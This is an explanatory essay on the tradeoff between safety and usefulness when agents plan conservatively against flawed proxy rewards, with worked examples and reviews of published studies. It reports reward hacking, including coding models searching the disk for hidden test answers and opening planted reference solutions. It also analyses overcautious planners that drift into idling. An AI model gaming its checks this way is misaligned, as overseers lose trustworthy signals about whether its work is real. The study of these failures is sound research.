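# The capability cost of conservative planning against flawed proxy rewards

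## What is conservative planning, and how can its cost be measured?

Conservative planning is a way for artificial agents to make decisions when their stated goal may be wrong. An agent here is a program that observes the state of its surroundings, acts, and receives a numerical reward. Its policy assigns an action, or probabilities over actions, to each state. Reinforcement learning, a standard way to build such agents, adjusts the policy to maximize total reward over time.

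The true reward represents what the designer wants, but the agent cannot observe it directly. The designer therefore writes a proxy reward, or trains one from human judgments, to approximate it. A conservative planner gives up some proxy reward to reduce the risk from errors in the proxy. This tends to make the agent safer but less useful, and how much less useful depends on what the agent is compared with.

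### Reward hacking

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents to control a few cars in a traffic simulator where the other cars follow a model of human driving. In one scenario, cars on a ramp merge onto a highway. The true reward is for short commutes, and the proxy is mean velocity, a sensible measure because faster traffic means shorter trips in ordinary driving. With small neural networks, the agent learned to merge, which slowed the highway slightly. With larger networks, it learned to park its car on the ramp. Highway cars greatly outnumber ramp cars, so mean velocity rose, but the average commute got much longer because the people on the ramp never arrived.

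This is reward hacking, which means scoring high on the proxy reward while doing badly on the true reward. Pan and colleagues built nine flawed proxies across four environments. For five of the proxies, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable, abruptly in four cases. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define "badly" relative to a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. They call it reward hacking when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy would have earned.

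Current coding models have the same problem. Their training often uses passing a hidden test suite as a stand-in for a correct fix. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave frontier models twenty hard tasks from Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM, in a sandbox with the answers removed. Nearly every model still searched for the answers, first in the repository's history and eventually across the whole disk, mostly on the hardest problems. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, planted reference solutions and tests where the models could find them. With unmodified prompts, the five models opened those files in 22.7% to 47.7% of runs. A copied fix may be good code, and it earns the same reward, but the designer wanted a model that can work out fixes itself.

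### Why limit optimization at all?

The obvious remedy is a better proxy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out how good it would have to be. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the value of a policy π under two rewards. The pair is hackable, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

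Two rewards are hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise one reward while lowering the other. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, and a policy change that raises the proxy reward cannot lower the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the proxy counts only the attic. Cleaning just the attic then scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms (1 against 0) but lower on the true reward (1 against 2), so the proxy and the true reward are a hackable pair. If the proxy counts both the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, at least when the robot can't randomize over which rooms it cleans.

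Even that proxy fails if the robot can randomize. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, scores 0.5 on both rewards. Cleaning the kitchen always and the attic 40% of the time scores 0.4 on the proxy and 1.4 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, over the set of all stationary policies (those that depend only on the current state and may randomize), two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same value.

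The reason is geometric. Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state. These points fill a solid region. A reward is a direction through the region, and a policy's value is how far along that direction its point lies. If two rewards point in different directions, some small step from any interior point increases value under one reward and decreases it under the other. The argument requires only a set of policies with some volume, so it still applies when the set is limited to policies that are close to optimal on the proxy.

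Skalse and colleagues show, however, that a useful unhackable proxy always exists for a finite set of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a small correction (the policies' points must not all lie on one line) and extends the analysis from flawed rewards to flawed models of how the world responds to actions. The guarantee does not hold for flawed world models, even when the set of policies is finite.

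The theorem shows that a harmful step exists, but training may never take it. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, optimized proxies in a large collection of small artificial environments and found that the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. That is common enough to worry about, though the rate for randomly generated rewards may not hold for rewards that people design. Still, Skalse and colleagues conclude that a designer who cannot write an equivalent proxy must get safety another way, by restricting the available policies, controlling how hard the agent optimizes, or giving up on reward optimization altogether.

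### Uncertainty alone does not make an agent cautious

One might hope that an agent which knows its reward could be wrong will be careful of its own accord. In general it will not. Suppose the agent holds a probability distribution over possible rewards R and maximizes expected total reward. For a given policy, let F(s,a) be how often it takes action a in state s, with later visits counting for less. The policy's value under R is the sum of R(s,a)·F(s,a) over all states and actions. F does not depend on R, so the average over rewards passes straight through the sum:

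E[Σ R(s,a)·F(s,a)] = Σ E[R(s,a)]·F(s,a).

The right-hand side is the policy's value under the mean reward. An agent that is unsure of its reward and maximizes the expectation therefore behaves exactly like an agent that is certain of the mean. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proves this by adapting an earlier result by Ramachandran and Amir. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues developed a method to infer how unsure a robot should be about its reward. They planned for the worst case because planning for the expected reward would have ignored that uncertainty.

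The equivalence assumes that the agent learns nothing more about the reward before acting. Bad possibilities still matter because they lower the mean, but the agent has no extra aversion to risk, so it is indifferent between a sure 7 and a gamble that averages 7.

### Three routes

Suppose a robot can idle, which is worth 0, or take one of two routes. The known route is worth 6, and the proxy scores the new route at 10. A robot that maximizes the proxy takes the new route.

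In Case A, the new route's true value is 10 with probability 0.9 and −100 with probability 0.1. Its expected value is 9 − 10 = −1, so the known route is the better choice. A worst-case planner, which picks the plan whose lowest plausible value is highest, takes the known route. An ordinary maximizer of expected true reward does too, so the cautious choice here requires no special rule.

In Case B the bad outcome is only −20, so the new route now has an expected value of 9 − 2 = 7. The worst-case planner compares the worst cases, which are −20, 6 and 0, and stays on the known route, giving up 1 in expected value.

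Case C is the same as Case B, except that the agent gives a 1% chance that the known route is worth −1. This lowers the known route's expected value only slightly, from 6 to 5.93. But the worst cases are now −20, −1 and 0, so the planner idles and gives up 7.

### The cost of caution

The cost of caution is the expected true reward that a cautious plan gives up compared with the best plan available on the same information. In the three cases it is 0, 1 and 7. It can't be negative, because no plan has a higher expected true reward than the best one. Published results usually use other comparisons, two of which should be distinguished. One compares the cautious agent with an agent that knows the true reward, and the other compares it with an agent that simply maximizes the proxy.

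| Expected true reward | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan on the same information | known route, 6 | new route, 7 | new route, 7 |
| Worst-case plan | known route, 6 | known route, 6 | idle, 0 |
| Cost of caution | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Shortfall against an agent that knows the true reward | 3.6 | 3.6 | 9.59 |
| Shortfall against an agent that maximizes the proxy | −7 | 1 | 7 |

The agent that knows the true reward takes the new route when it is good and falls back when it is not, which earns 9.6 on average in Cases A and B. (The figure for Case C treats the two risks as independent.) *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) uses this comparison in its "performance loss", which measures the gap to the policy that is optimal in the true environment. This gap includes losses from the cautious agent's ignorance as well as from its caution. In Case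 A, the robot falls 3.6 short, although no plan based on what it knew would have done better.

The cautious robot can do better than the proxy maximizer, as in Case A, where it comes out 7 ahead. Whether caution reduces capability by this measure depends entirely on how misleading the proxy was.

Engineers use a related measure, the price of robustness, due to Bertsimas and Sim. *On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs* (2025) defines it as the performance a robust solution loses in the nominal scenario, the one around which the uncertainties vary. If the nominal scenario is that the proxy is right, the price is 4 in Cases A and B and 10 in Case C. The measure is easy to compute, but it leaves out the possibility that the proxy is wrong, which is the reason for caution. In Case A, the price is 4 even though the cautious decision leaves the robot better off on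 average.

If an agent's probabilities are right, conservative planning can at best match maximizing expected true reward. The argument for it must be that the probabilities may be wrong. In Case B, the known route is better when the chance of the bad outcome is above 13.3%. An agent that believes this chance is 10% when it is 20% expects 7 from the new route but gets 4 on average, 2 less than the worst-case planner. Such errors do not cancel out, because an agent choosing among many plans tends to pick one whose value it has overestimated.

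The argument against worst-case planning is that it ignores probabilities. If the 10% risk in Case B fell to one in a million, the planner would still refuse the new route, at a cost of almost 4. Case C shows that adding one more hypothesis, however unlikely, can make things worse. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026), which itself uses worst-case planning, warns that the policy becomes overly cautious if the set of plausible rewards is too broad. *Flexible Near Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (2026) points out that both the average and the worst-case objective can favor a policy that is far below the best one under some model. For example, the expected-value maximizer in Case B ends up 26 below the best choice when the new route turns out badly, and the worst-case planner in Case C ends up 10 below it when the new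 route turns out well.

### Measuring the cost in simulators

Outside toy examples, nobody can measure the true reward directly, so researchers measure these gaps in simulators. They write both rewards, train the agent on the proxy, and score it with the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues did this with a penalty that grows as the agent visits states and takes actions that are rare under the base policy. The table gives median true rewards for the version of the penalty that covers both states and actions. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

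| Environment | Proxy only | Base policy | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −57.38 | −2.28 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Glucose monitoring | −599.0 | −72.6 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic response | −29.57 | −12.26 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 2.35 | 5.86 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The cost of caution is negative in all four environments when measured against the proxy maximizer, and hugely negative in the first two. The results vary more when the comparison is with training on the true reward. The cautious policy captured about 85% of the available improvement over the base policy in traffic and glucose monitoring, but only about 11% in the pandemic simulator. This may be because the pandemic proxy leaves out the political cost of lockdowns. In the gridworld, the cautious policy beat the one trained on the true reward. Training on the true reward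 must therefore have missed the best policy, so the last column is only a rough ceiling.

These figures also make caution look somewhat better than it is. Laidlaw and colleagues report the penalty strength that scored best on the true reward in each environment, and Liu and colleagues object that a designer who cannot see the true reward could not choose it this way. Neither comparison isolates the cost of caution itself. Measuring that would also require running the best plan available given the agent's own information, and finding that plan requires a defensible probability distribution over rewards.

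### Three ways to be conservative

Some conservative planners, such as the robots of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, avoid states unlike anything the designer had in mind or the agent encountered in training. Others plan for the worst case, as in the three-route example. The method of Liu and colleagues does this by optimizing for the least favorable reward among all those that correlate with the proxy to a given degree. The rest optimize mildly, either by stopping the optimization early, as Karwowski and colleagues propose, or by choosing at random among the better-scoring actions of a trusted source, as an agent called a quantilizer does.

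## What does an agent lose by avoiding states it has not seen?

An agent has to work out where its reward is reliable before it can avoid unfamiliar states. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do this with inverse reward design, which treats the proxy reward as evidence about what the designer wants and interprets that evidence based on the environment the designer had in mind.

In the running example, an engineer named Alice builds a robot that drives to a target. She expects it to encounter only dirt and grass, so she writes a proxy that rewards reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. Then the robot goes somewhere with lava. The proxy assigns lava some value, but Alice never considered that value because it made no difference in the places where she tested the robot.

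### Inferring the true reward from the proxy

The method assumes that a route's reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of dirt cells on the route. If φ is the list of feature counts and w is the list of weights, the reward is w·φ.

Let p be the weights that Alice wrote down, and w a candidate for the true weights. Let φₚ be the average feature counts the robot would produce in the training environment by optimizing p. The model of Alice is

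P(p | w) ∝ exp(β · w·φₚ).

This means that Alice is more likely to write a given proxy the better the behavior it produces in training, as judged by the true reward. The parameter β describes her skill. At β = 0 she picks proxies at random, and as β grows she almost always picks one of the best. Bayes' rule turns this model around to give the robot's beliefs about the true weights:

P(w | p) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w·φₚ) / Z(w).

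P(w) is the prior, what the robot believed before it saw the proxy. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β · w·φ) over every proxy Alice could have written, so a candidate doesn't become more probable just because it gives all behavior high reward. Computing Z exactly would require solving a planning problem for every possible proxy, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it by summing over either a limited sample of proxies or a set of routes. Summing over routes gives the robot the same beliefs as watching β demonstrations of the behavior that the proxy produces in training, and β is larger when the robot trusts Alice's skill more.

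Suppose the robot's route in training crosses eight cells of dirt, two of grass and one target. Then

w·φₚ = 8·w(dirt) + 2·w(grass) + 1·w(target) + 0·w(lava).

No route in the training environment contains lava, so the weight on lava drops out, including from Z. If the prior treats the lava weight as independent of the others, the proxy does not change the robot's beliefs about lava. A higher β does not help, because even a perfect designer's proxy carries no information about lava if the designer never had to deal with any.

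The same reasoning applies to some cases of reward hacking. If two sensors always agree in training, the robot's behavior in training depends only on the combined weight that the reward gives their readings. A reward based on either sensor therefore explains Alice's proxy equally well. The two rewards differ only in cells where the sensors give different readings.

### From uncertainty to avoidance

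Maximizing expected reward would not keep the robot off the lava, because the expected reward of lava is still 0, as Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, points out in a comment on *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (michaelcohen, 2020). In some experiments, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set dirt at +0.1 and grass at −0.2, so the robot would choose to drive over lava rather than grass.

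Their robot instead samples reward weights from its beliefs and plans for the worst of them. The sampled weights for dirt and grass vary little, but those for lava vary widely, and some make lava terrible. A route through lava therefore has a very bad worst case, while a longer route over familiar ground does not. The result also depends on the reference point from which the robot measures each sampled reward.

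The robot can look for the worst sampled reward once for the whole route or separately at each step, and the step-by-step version is more conservative. For example, a route might cross one cell each of two new terrains. Under one sampled reward, the cells are worth −10 and +10, and under another they are worth +10 and −10. The whole-route minimum is 0 because the route totals 0 under both rewards. The step-by-step version adds up the worst value for each cell and scores the route at −20, which is not its total under either reward.

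In a preliminary comparison, the step-by-step version was much better at keeping the robot out of the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect this is because their sample is a rough approximation of the robot's beliefs. The whole-route version works only if a single sampled reward contains the worst case for every terrain, whereas the step-by-step version needs only one suitable sample per terrain. If they are right, some of the extra caution makes up for imprecise inference, and better inference might make that caution unnecessary.

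Drawing more samples makes the inference more accurate but also makes the robot more cautious. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the lowest value in a sample falls around a low percentile of the full distribution, a measure of risk known as Value-at-Risk. For a continuous distribution, the lowest of N samples falls on average at the fraction 1/(N+1), about the 9th percentile for 10 samples and the 1st for 99.

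### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The experiment's four versions differed in what the robot sensed and how the proxy failed.

| Version | What the robot senses | Why the proxy fails |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | An indicator for each terrain, including lava | The weight on lava is arbitrary |
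| Reward hacking | Two sensors, each with indicators for dirt, grass and target | Lava looks like the target to the sensor that the proxy relies on |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers per cell, distributed differently for each terrain | A reward fitted to 1,000 examples of safe terrain gives lava an arbitrary value |
| Classifier | The same 50 numbers | A classifier that knows only the safe terrains labels lava as one of them |

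The last two versions are the more realistic ones, because the designer has forgotten that lava exists and has built nothing to detect it.

With both kinds of indicators, the cautious robot drove over lava less often than a robot that took the proxy literally. The results with raw observations were essentially the same. The classifier version was much harder for every method. The bar charts have no printed values, but their axis runs to 40% of runs for the two indicator versions and to 80% for the other two.

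Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the literal robot does badly in the classifier experiments because there is a good chance that the classifier labels at least one lava cell as the target. They also suggest that the cautious robot has a harder inference problem than before. It has to find a linear reward on the raw numbers that reproduces behavior planned on the classifier's labels, and also discover which parts of that reward are uncertain.

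These experiments show that the method can keep a robot away from something its designer forgot, but not what the robot loses by avoiding it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured only the share of runs in which the robot touched lava. They did not report the true reward, the length of the routes or how often the robot reached the target. A robot that never moved would get a perfect score as long as it didn't start on lava. They also used lava contact to choose among planning methods before the main experiment, so excessive caution could not count against a method at that stage either.

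Lavaland probably favors avoidance because only one cell in twenty is new. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark that the robot can usually still find a route similar to those available in training. If each cell had an independent 5% chance of being new, a given 20-cell route would have a 36% chance of containing no new cells. If each cell had a 30% chance, fewer than one route in a thousand would contain none. Lavaland's maps group similar cells together, so these numbers do not describe it exactly, but the loss from avoidance should rise steeply as unfamiliar states become more common.

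### The pot of gold

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that avoids lava this way would also avoid a giant pot of gold if it had never seen one. In a 2021 AXRP podcast interview, Hadfield-Menell gives the example of a magic carpet that would carry the robot straight to its goal. Given what the robot knows, the unfamiliar cell is as likely to be the carpet as the lava.

Suppose the robot can enter a new cell whose true value is −10, 0 or +10 with equal probability, or stay out and get 0. A worst-case planner never enters because the worst case is −10, so it misses out on 10 one time in three.

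Even so, the robot loses nothing on average by avoiding the cell, because entering is worth (−10 + 0 + 10)/3 = 0, which is no better than staying out. A robot that knew the cell's value would earn 3.33 on average, but it would earn more because of that knowledge rather than because it was less cautious.

A worst-case planner stays out of an unseen state however large the possible gain, so it loses expected reward whenever entering is worthwhile on average. If the good outcome is worth 40 instead of 10, the planner gives up an average of 10. If the good outcome is worth 1,000, it gives up an average of 330.

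Caution can also lose reward when the cell itself is worth nothing on average but lies on a shortcut. Suppose crossing the cell saves 3 in time and fuel. Crossing is then worth 3 on average and −7 at worst, so the planner goes around and loses 3. This is probably the main kind of loss in a world like Lavaland, and comparing route lengths would have revealed it.

The loss grows if the robot will face the same choice many times and can learn from experience. With the original values, if the robot has ten chances to enter and its owner reports the cell's true value after the first visit, it could enter once and return only if the cell is good. That would earn (−10 + 0 + 100)/3 = 30 on average. The worst-case planner never enters, so it earns nothing and the cell stays unfamiliar. This assumes that a bad outcome loses only 10. If it destroys the robot, a single visit could lose more than all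 the later visits would earn.

### Averaging instead of avoiding

The robot's beliefs in this example are symmetric, but people usually know more. A designer may know, for instance, that unfamiliar terrain is far more likely to wreck a robot than to speed it up, and could put this into the robot's prior and let the robot maximize expected reward.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, argues for this approach in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize for it. Armstrong considers an AI that knows which variables might matter but not which of them do. Some are valuable in proportion to their amount. Others, such as the existence of conscious minds, may be necessary for anything else to have value. Others, such as suffering, become disastrous if they go too far in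 the wrong direction.

Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 variables is necessary, and an AI doesn't know which. If it lets one variable fail, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying everything of value. An AI that averages over the possibilities counts this risk as losing a thousandth of the total value, and accepts it only for a larger gain. An AI that plans for the worst case acts as if every variable were necessary, so it never accepts the risk. If one variable has already failed, the worst-case AI would sacrifice almost any amount of ordinary goods for a tiny chance of restoring it.

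Armstrong's main argument, which is more general, is that anyone who prefers the worst-case rule must have some reason to think it will work better. The designer can use that reason as information to improve the average, by asking how bad the feared problem would be and how much is worth giving up to avoid it. Armstrong does not claim to have fully proved this.

Suppose new terrain has a 5% chance of being lava-like, worth −100, and a 10% chance of being worth +10, and is otherwise worth 0. Entering is worth −5 + 1 = −4 on average, so a robot that maximizes average reward stays out. Now suppose the new terrain reflects the sky and looks like a puddle, which cuts the chance of −100 to 0.5%. Entering is now worth −0.5 + 1 = +0.5 on average, so the robot enters. A worst-case planner stays out both times. Averaging can separate dangerous new terrain from harmless new terrain, but only because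 someone supplied the probabilities.

In the AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell defends risk aversion as a way to build in the knowledge that failures can be catastrophic without having to say exactly how likely they are. His defense is close to Armstrong's view. The host, Daniel Filan, pointed out that making extreme values more likely in both directions would not be enough, since the good extremes would offset the bad ones, and Hadfield-Menell agreed. The prior would need a heavy tail on the bad side only. Both sides would accept averaging over a good enough prior, but they disagree about whether designers can write one. Armstrong admits that people may be too clever for their own good when they try to account for all their preferences, in which case the cruder worst-case rule could be safer in practice, but he thinks averaging is still likely to be safer.

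One reader of Armstrong's essay defended using the minimum when there is an opponent. If an enemy has laid landmines and wants the vehicle to hit one, a driver who can't predict the enemy should plan for the worst placement. No opponent places the lava, but the agent's errors still aren't random, because it tends to choose plans it has overestimated.

### When a key variable is missing

Armstrong concedes that averaging fails if a key variable is missing. If an AI's goals include only economic output and human survival, no weighting of those two will make it take human happiness into account.

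*Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, a response to earlier posts by Armstrong, argues that averaging over possible rewards can fail even when the correct one is among them. Suppose an agent considers ten rewards equally likely and one of them is correct. A plan that gains 2 under each of the nine wrong rewards and loses 17 under the correct one has an average value of 1.8 − 1.7 = +0.1, so an agent that averages prefers it to doing nothing. The 10% weight on the correct reward determines how much loss under that reward the agent will accept in exchange for gains under the others, but it does not guarantee that a tenth of the benefits will come under the correct reward.

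Armstrong replied that the damage is limited if the possible rewards include steep penalties for losing anything important. In the example above, a loss of 100 under the correct reward would have been enough to rule the plan out. The essay's author hoped that plausible rewards would also tend to agree with one another, since they all have to explain the same data, but this did not seem quite enough. This agreement helps least with unfamiliar states. In Lavaland, the plausible rewards agree about dirt and grass but disagree about lava, for which there are no data.

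A worst-case planner would reject the plan in the ten-reward example because of the −17, but it has no protection against a variable that is missing from every reward it considers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that sees terrain only as red, green and blue color values. Probably no weighted sum of those values would come close to the true reward, so their method could not be expected to work well. Hadfield-Menell's thesis gives general conditions under which optimizing any fixed but incomplete description of someone's preferences leads to arbitrarily large losses. The risk of missing variables is therefore a reason to give the agent more features, whichever planning rule it uses.

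Extra features do little harm to an agent that learns and averages. In the AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell describes simulations in which a person repeatedly tells a robot which of ten actions to take, and the robot infers what the person wants. A robot that lacked relevant features could become confidently wrong and even disobey the first order. When the robot had irrelevant features instead, it eventually learned to ignore them.

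Extra features can make a worst-case planner avoid harmless states, because any feature that was absent in training has an undetermined weight, just as lava does. A robot that registers door color and has seen only white doors has no evidence that blue ones are safe. If a robot has 50 irrelevant features, and each has a 1% chance of taking an unfamiliar value in a given state, about 39% of states will contain something new. A cautious designer therefore has to include enough features for the robot to detect lava, while knowing that each added feature may give it another reason to avoid something harmless, such as a blue door.

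In the interview, Hadfield-Menell suggests adding whatever is missing to the training environment. A company that makes household robots might build a warehouse full of mock living rooms. Once the warehouse has blue doors, the designer's proxy provides information about them. This works only for things that somebody thought to include.

### Telling harmless novelty from dangerous novelty

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, propose an agent that handles novelty without a list of features. Its rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for rewards as low as −L, for some large L. After a long run of high rewards, the agent has little to gain from change and much to lose. If its expected value falls to −1 or below, it hands control to a mentor, which is a human or a trusted policy.

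A small suspicion of disaster is enough to make the agent stop. Suppose a permanent disaster has begun with probability x, giving a reward of −L from then on, and the agent's value is otherwise at most 1. Its expected value is then at most 1 − (L+1)x, which reaches −1 when x = 2/(L+1). If L is 999, the agent stops at a 0.2% chance of disaster.

The suspicion comes from the agent's prior, which covers every computable environment. For any simple event that has not happened yet, such as the agent pressing the red button, the prior includes an environment that behaves normally until the event and is a disaster afterwards. Nothing the agent has seen can rule this environment out, and it gets more weight the shorter the rule for recognizing the event is. An event therefore counts as novel here if it has not happened before and a short program can recognize it.

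Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if the agent, acting without the mentor, takes an action that makes an event E happen for the nth time, then

n · log²(n+1) > L · 2^(−K(E)−C).

K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes E, C is a constant, and the logarithm is to base 2. If the right-hand side is 1,000, the inequality first holds at n = 37, so the mentors have to bring about the event 36 times before the agent may do it alone. Doubling L raises that to 57. The same inequality applies whether E is harmful or beneficial.

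Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent does not distinguish good novel events from bad ones. It learns to do at least about as well as its best mentor, but it can't reach achievements that are beyond every mentor and simple enough to describe. michaelcohen reported a similar problem with an earlier pessimistic agent, designed with Marcus Hutter, which might never become much better than a human at the level of pessimism that would make it safe. The newer agent is not computable, and Ebtekar and Cohen leave it to future experiments to test whether a practical version could acceptably balance performance and safety.

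They also note that some recent methods combine optimism about opportunities with pessimism about dangers, but that these methods need additional assumptions about the environment. The puddle example also assumed a probability that reflective terrain is deadly. For a related reason, Shah doubts that an agent can rely on caution without any knowledge of human values. It is unclear whether such a method could rule out every catastrophe and still be useful enough to replace other kinds of AI.

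## Why do cautious planners drift into doing nothing?

In Case C of the three-route example, the worst-case planner idled because idling was the only option without a bad outcome. The example had fixed the value of idling at 0 under every possible reward. Where the zero is set does not affect the choice of an agent that maximizes expected reward, but it can entirely determine a worst-case planner's choice.

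### Moving the zero

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe this problem in the appendix to their paper on inverse reward design. Suppose a robot can pick fruit in one of two orchards. Its owner wants either apples or pears, but the robot doesn't know which. The first orchard would yield 10 apples and 4 pears, and the second 3 apples and 5 pears. If only the wanted fruit counts, the first orchard is worth at least 4 and the second at least 3, so a worst-case planner chooses the first.

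If the robot counts fruit relative to the second orchard's yield, the second orchard scores 0 under both rewards. The first scores +7 if the owner wants apples and −1 if the owner wants pears, so its worst case is −1 and the planner goes to the second orchard. If the robot counts relative to the first orchard instead, the second scores −7 or +1, and the planner goes back to the first. Each time, the planner chooses the orchard that scores zero, even though the orchards and the difference between them under each reward stay the same.

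Adding a constant list c to every plan's features φ changes a plan's value under weights w from w·φ to w·φ + w·c. The extra term is the same for every plan, so it shifts all expected values equally and doesn't change their order. But the term differs from one reward to another, so it can shift the plans' worst cases by different amounts. Subtracting the second orchard's yield takes 3 off every plan under the apple reward and 5 off under the pear reward, which lowers the first orchard's worst case by 5 and the second's by 3.

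A plan that scores zero under every candidate reward has a worst case of zero, so another plan can beat it only by scoring above zero under every candidate. The more rewards the robot considers, the less often any plan does this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the resulting behavior clearly undesirable because the zero point of a feature is usually arbitrary.

The robot's beliefs about the reward don't determine where zero should be, so somebody has to pick a reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that shifting every feature in the training environment by a constant leaves the beliefs produced by inverse reward design unchanged. This makes sense because Alice's proxy is evidence about which behaviors she prefers over others, not about how good any of them is in absolute terms.

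### Three reference points

They tried three. The first assigns the robot's initial state a value of zero under every reward. The second assigns zero to the average feature counts that the proxy produced in training. The third compares each route with the other available routes, by subtracting

c(w) = log Σ exp(w·φ(ξ)),

where the sum runs over all routes ξ. This quantity is close to the value of the best route under w when one route is clearly best, so a route does well if it comes near the best under every candidate reward.

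The orchard example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the robot can also stay at the gate, and there is a 10% chance that the trees are protected, in which case each piece of fruit it picks gives a reward of −1. The apple and pear rewards each have a 45% probability. In training, the robot usually came home with 8 apples and 4 pears. The table gives each plan's worst case.

| Reference point | First orchard | Second orchard | Stay at the gate | Choice | Cost of caution |
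|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state (no fruit) | −14 | −8 | 0 | Stay | 4.9 |
| Training harvest | −2 | −5 | −8 | First orchard | 0 |
| Other plans | −14 | −8 | −10 | Second orchard | 2.1 |

The expected values are 4.9, 2.8 and 0, wherever the zero is set. The same beliefs and worst-case rule therefore lead to three different choices, and caution can make the robot lose anywhere from none to all of the reward it could have expected.

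With the initial state as the reference, staying put always scores 0, so a single candidate reward that penalizes picking fruit is enough to keep the robot at the gate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a robot that knows almost nothing about its reward probably should stay where it is. But the robot also stays when it knows quite a lot, which is a problem. With the training harvest as the reference, idling also has a bad worst case, because an idle robot falls 8 short of the reference if the owner wants apples. The robot then defaults to something like what it did in training.

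In their preliminary comparison, the training reference did best. They think this is because the test maps resembled the training maps, so the robot could usually find a familiar kind of route. They expect the right choice of reference to depend on the situation. The robot that used the initial state as its reference touched lava more often than the one that used the training reference, so it presumably kept driving in at least some runs.

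The appendix also compares taking one minimum over the whole route with taking a separate minimum at each step, which kept the robot out of the lava more reliably. Step-by-step minima are also easier to plan with, because each cell's lowest sampled value can serve as an ordinary reward for that cell, whereas the whole-route minimum needs a special method based on linear programming. But they make the planner more likely to choose the zero option. Suppose a route crosses two cells, worth −1 and +3 under one reward and +3 and −1 under the other, and staying put is worth 0. The route earns 2 under either reward, so the whole-route planner takes it. The step-by-step planner values the route at −2 and stays put, even though taking the route is better under both rewards.

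### When every path has a disaster on it

Worst-case planners had this trouble well before anyone applied them to flawed rewards. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe an experiment that Gaskett published in 2003 with a pessimistic version of Q-learning. Ordinary Q-learning keeps an estimate, Q(s,a), of the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. Each new experience moves the estimate a little, so good and bad luck average out. The pessimistic version, which Heger introduced in 1994, uses this update instead:

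Q̂(s,a) ← min( Q̂(s,a), r + γ · max Q̂(s′,a′) ).

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, γ discounts later rewards, and the maximum runs over the next actions a′. An action's estimate can never rise, so one unlucky step lowers it permanently.

Heger gives a good example of why someone might want this. One policy earns 311 on average but can earn as little as 44, while another always earns 310 (leaving out a small amount common to both). A worst-case learner picks the second policy, giving up 1 in expected reward to raise the minimum by 266.

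Gaskett tried the rule in a grid world with a cliff and random outcomes, and found that its extreme pessimism could do more harm than good. Suppose each step has a 10% chance of slipping the agent one cell toward the cliff. An agent four cells from the edge has a 1 in 10,000 chance of slipping over it in its next four steps. But once the pessimistic learner has seen each slip once, it combines them in its estimates and treats the fall as certain. Every path to the goal then looks as bad as walking off the edge, so the agent has no reason to prefer the goal to anything else.

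Gaskett's compromise was to assume that the next action will be a mix of the best and the worst, with weights 1 − β and β. At β = 0.5, the learner was about as pessimistic as Heger's but, unlike Heger's, it sometimes reached the goal. Heger proposed another fix, which ignores outcomes less likely than a chosen threshold.

Heger's rule takes the minimum over chance events, whereas the robot in inverse reward design takes it over possible rewards, so Gaskett's result does not measure how much a planner uncertain about its reward would lose. But both rules go wrong because they give a remote possibility the same weight as a likely one, and in most interesting environments every active plan has some remote possibility of disaster. Cohen and Hutter cite Gaskett's finding in their paper on a pessimistic agent, which ignores its least probable world models and has a mentor because pessimism discourages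 exploration.

### Charging the agent for its effects

A side-effect penalty avoids the need for a list of possible rewards. The agent pursues its proxy reward but is penalized whenever it changes the world or its own future options. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) observe that designers can correct a bad reward after seeing its results but can't undo the damage the agent has done in the meantime. Their agent should therefore stay able to pursue the correct reward later, whatever that turns out to be.

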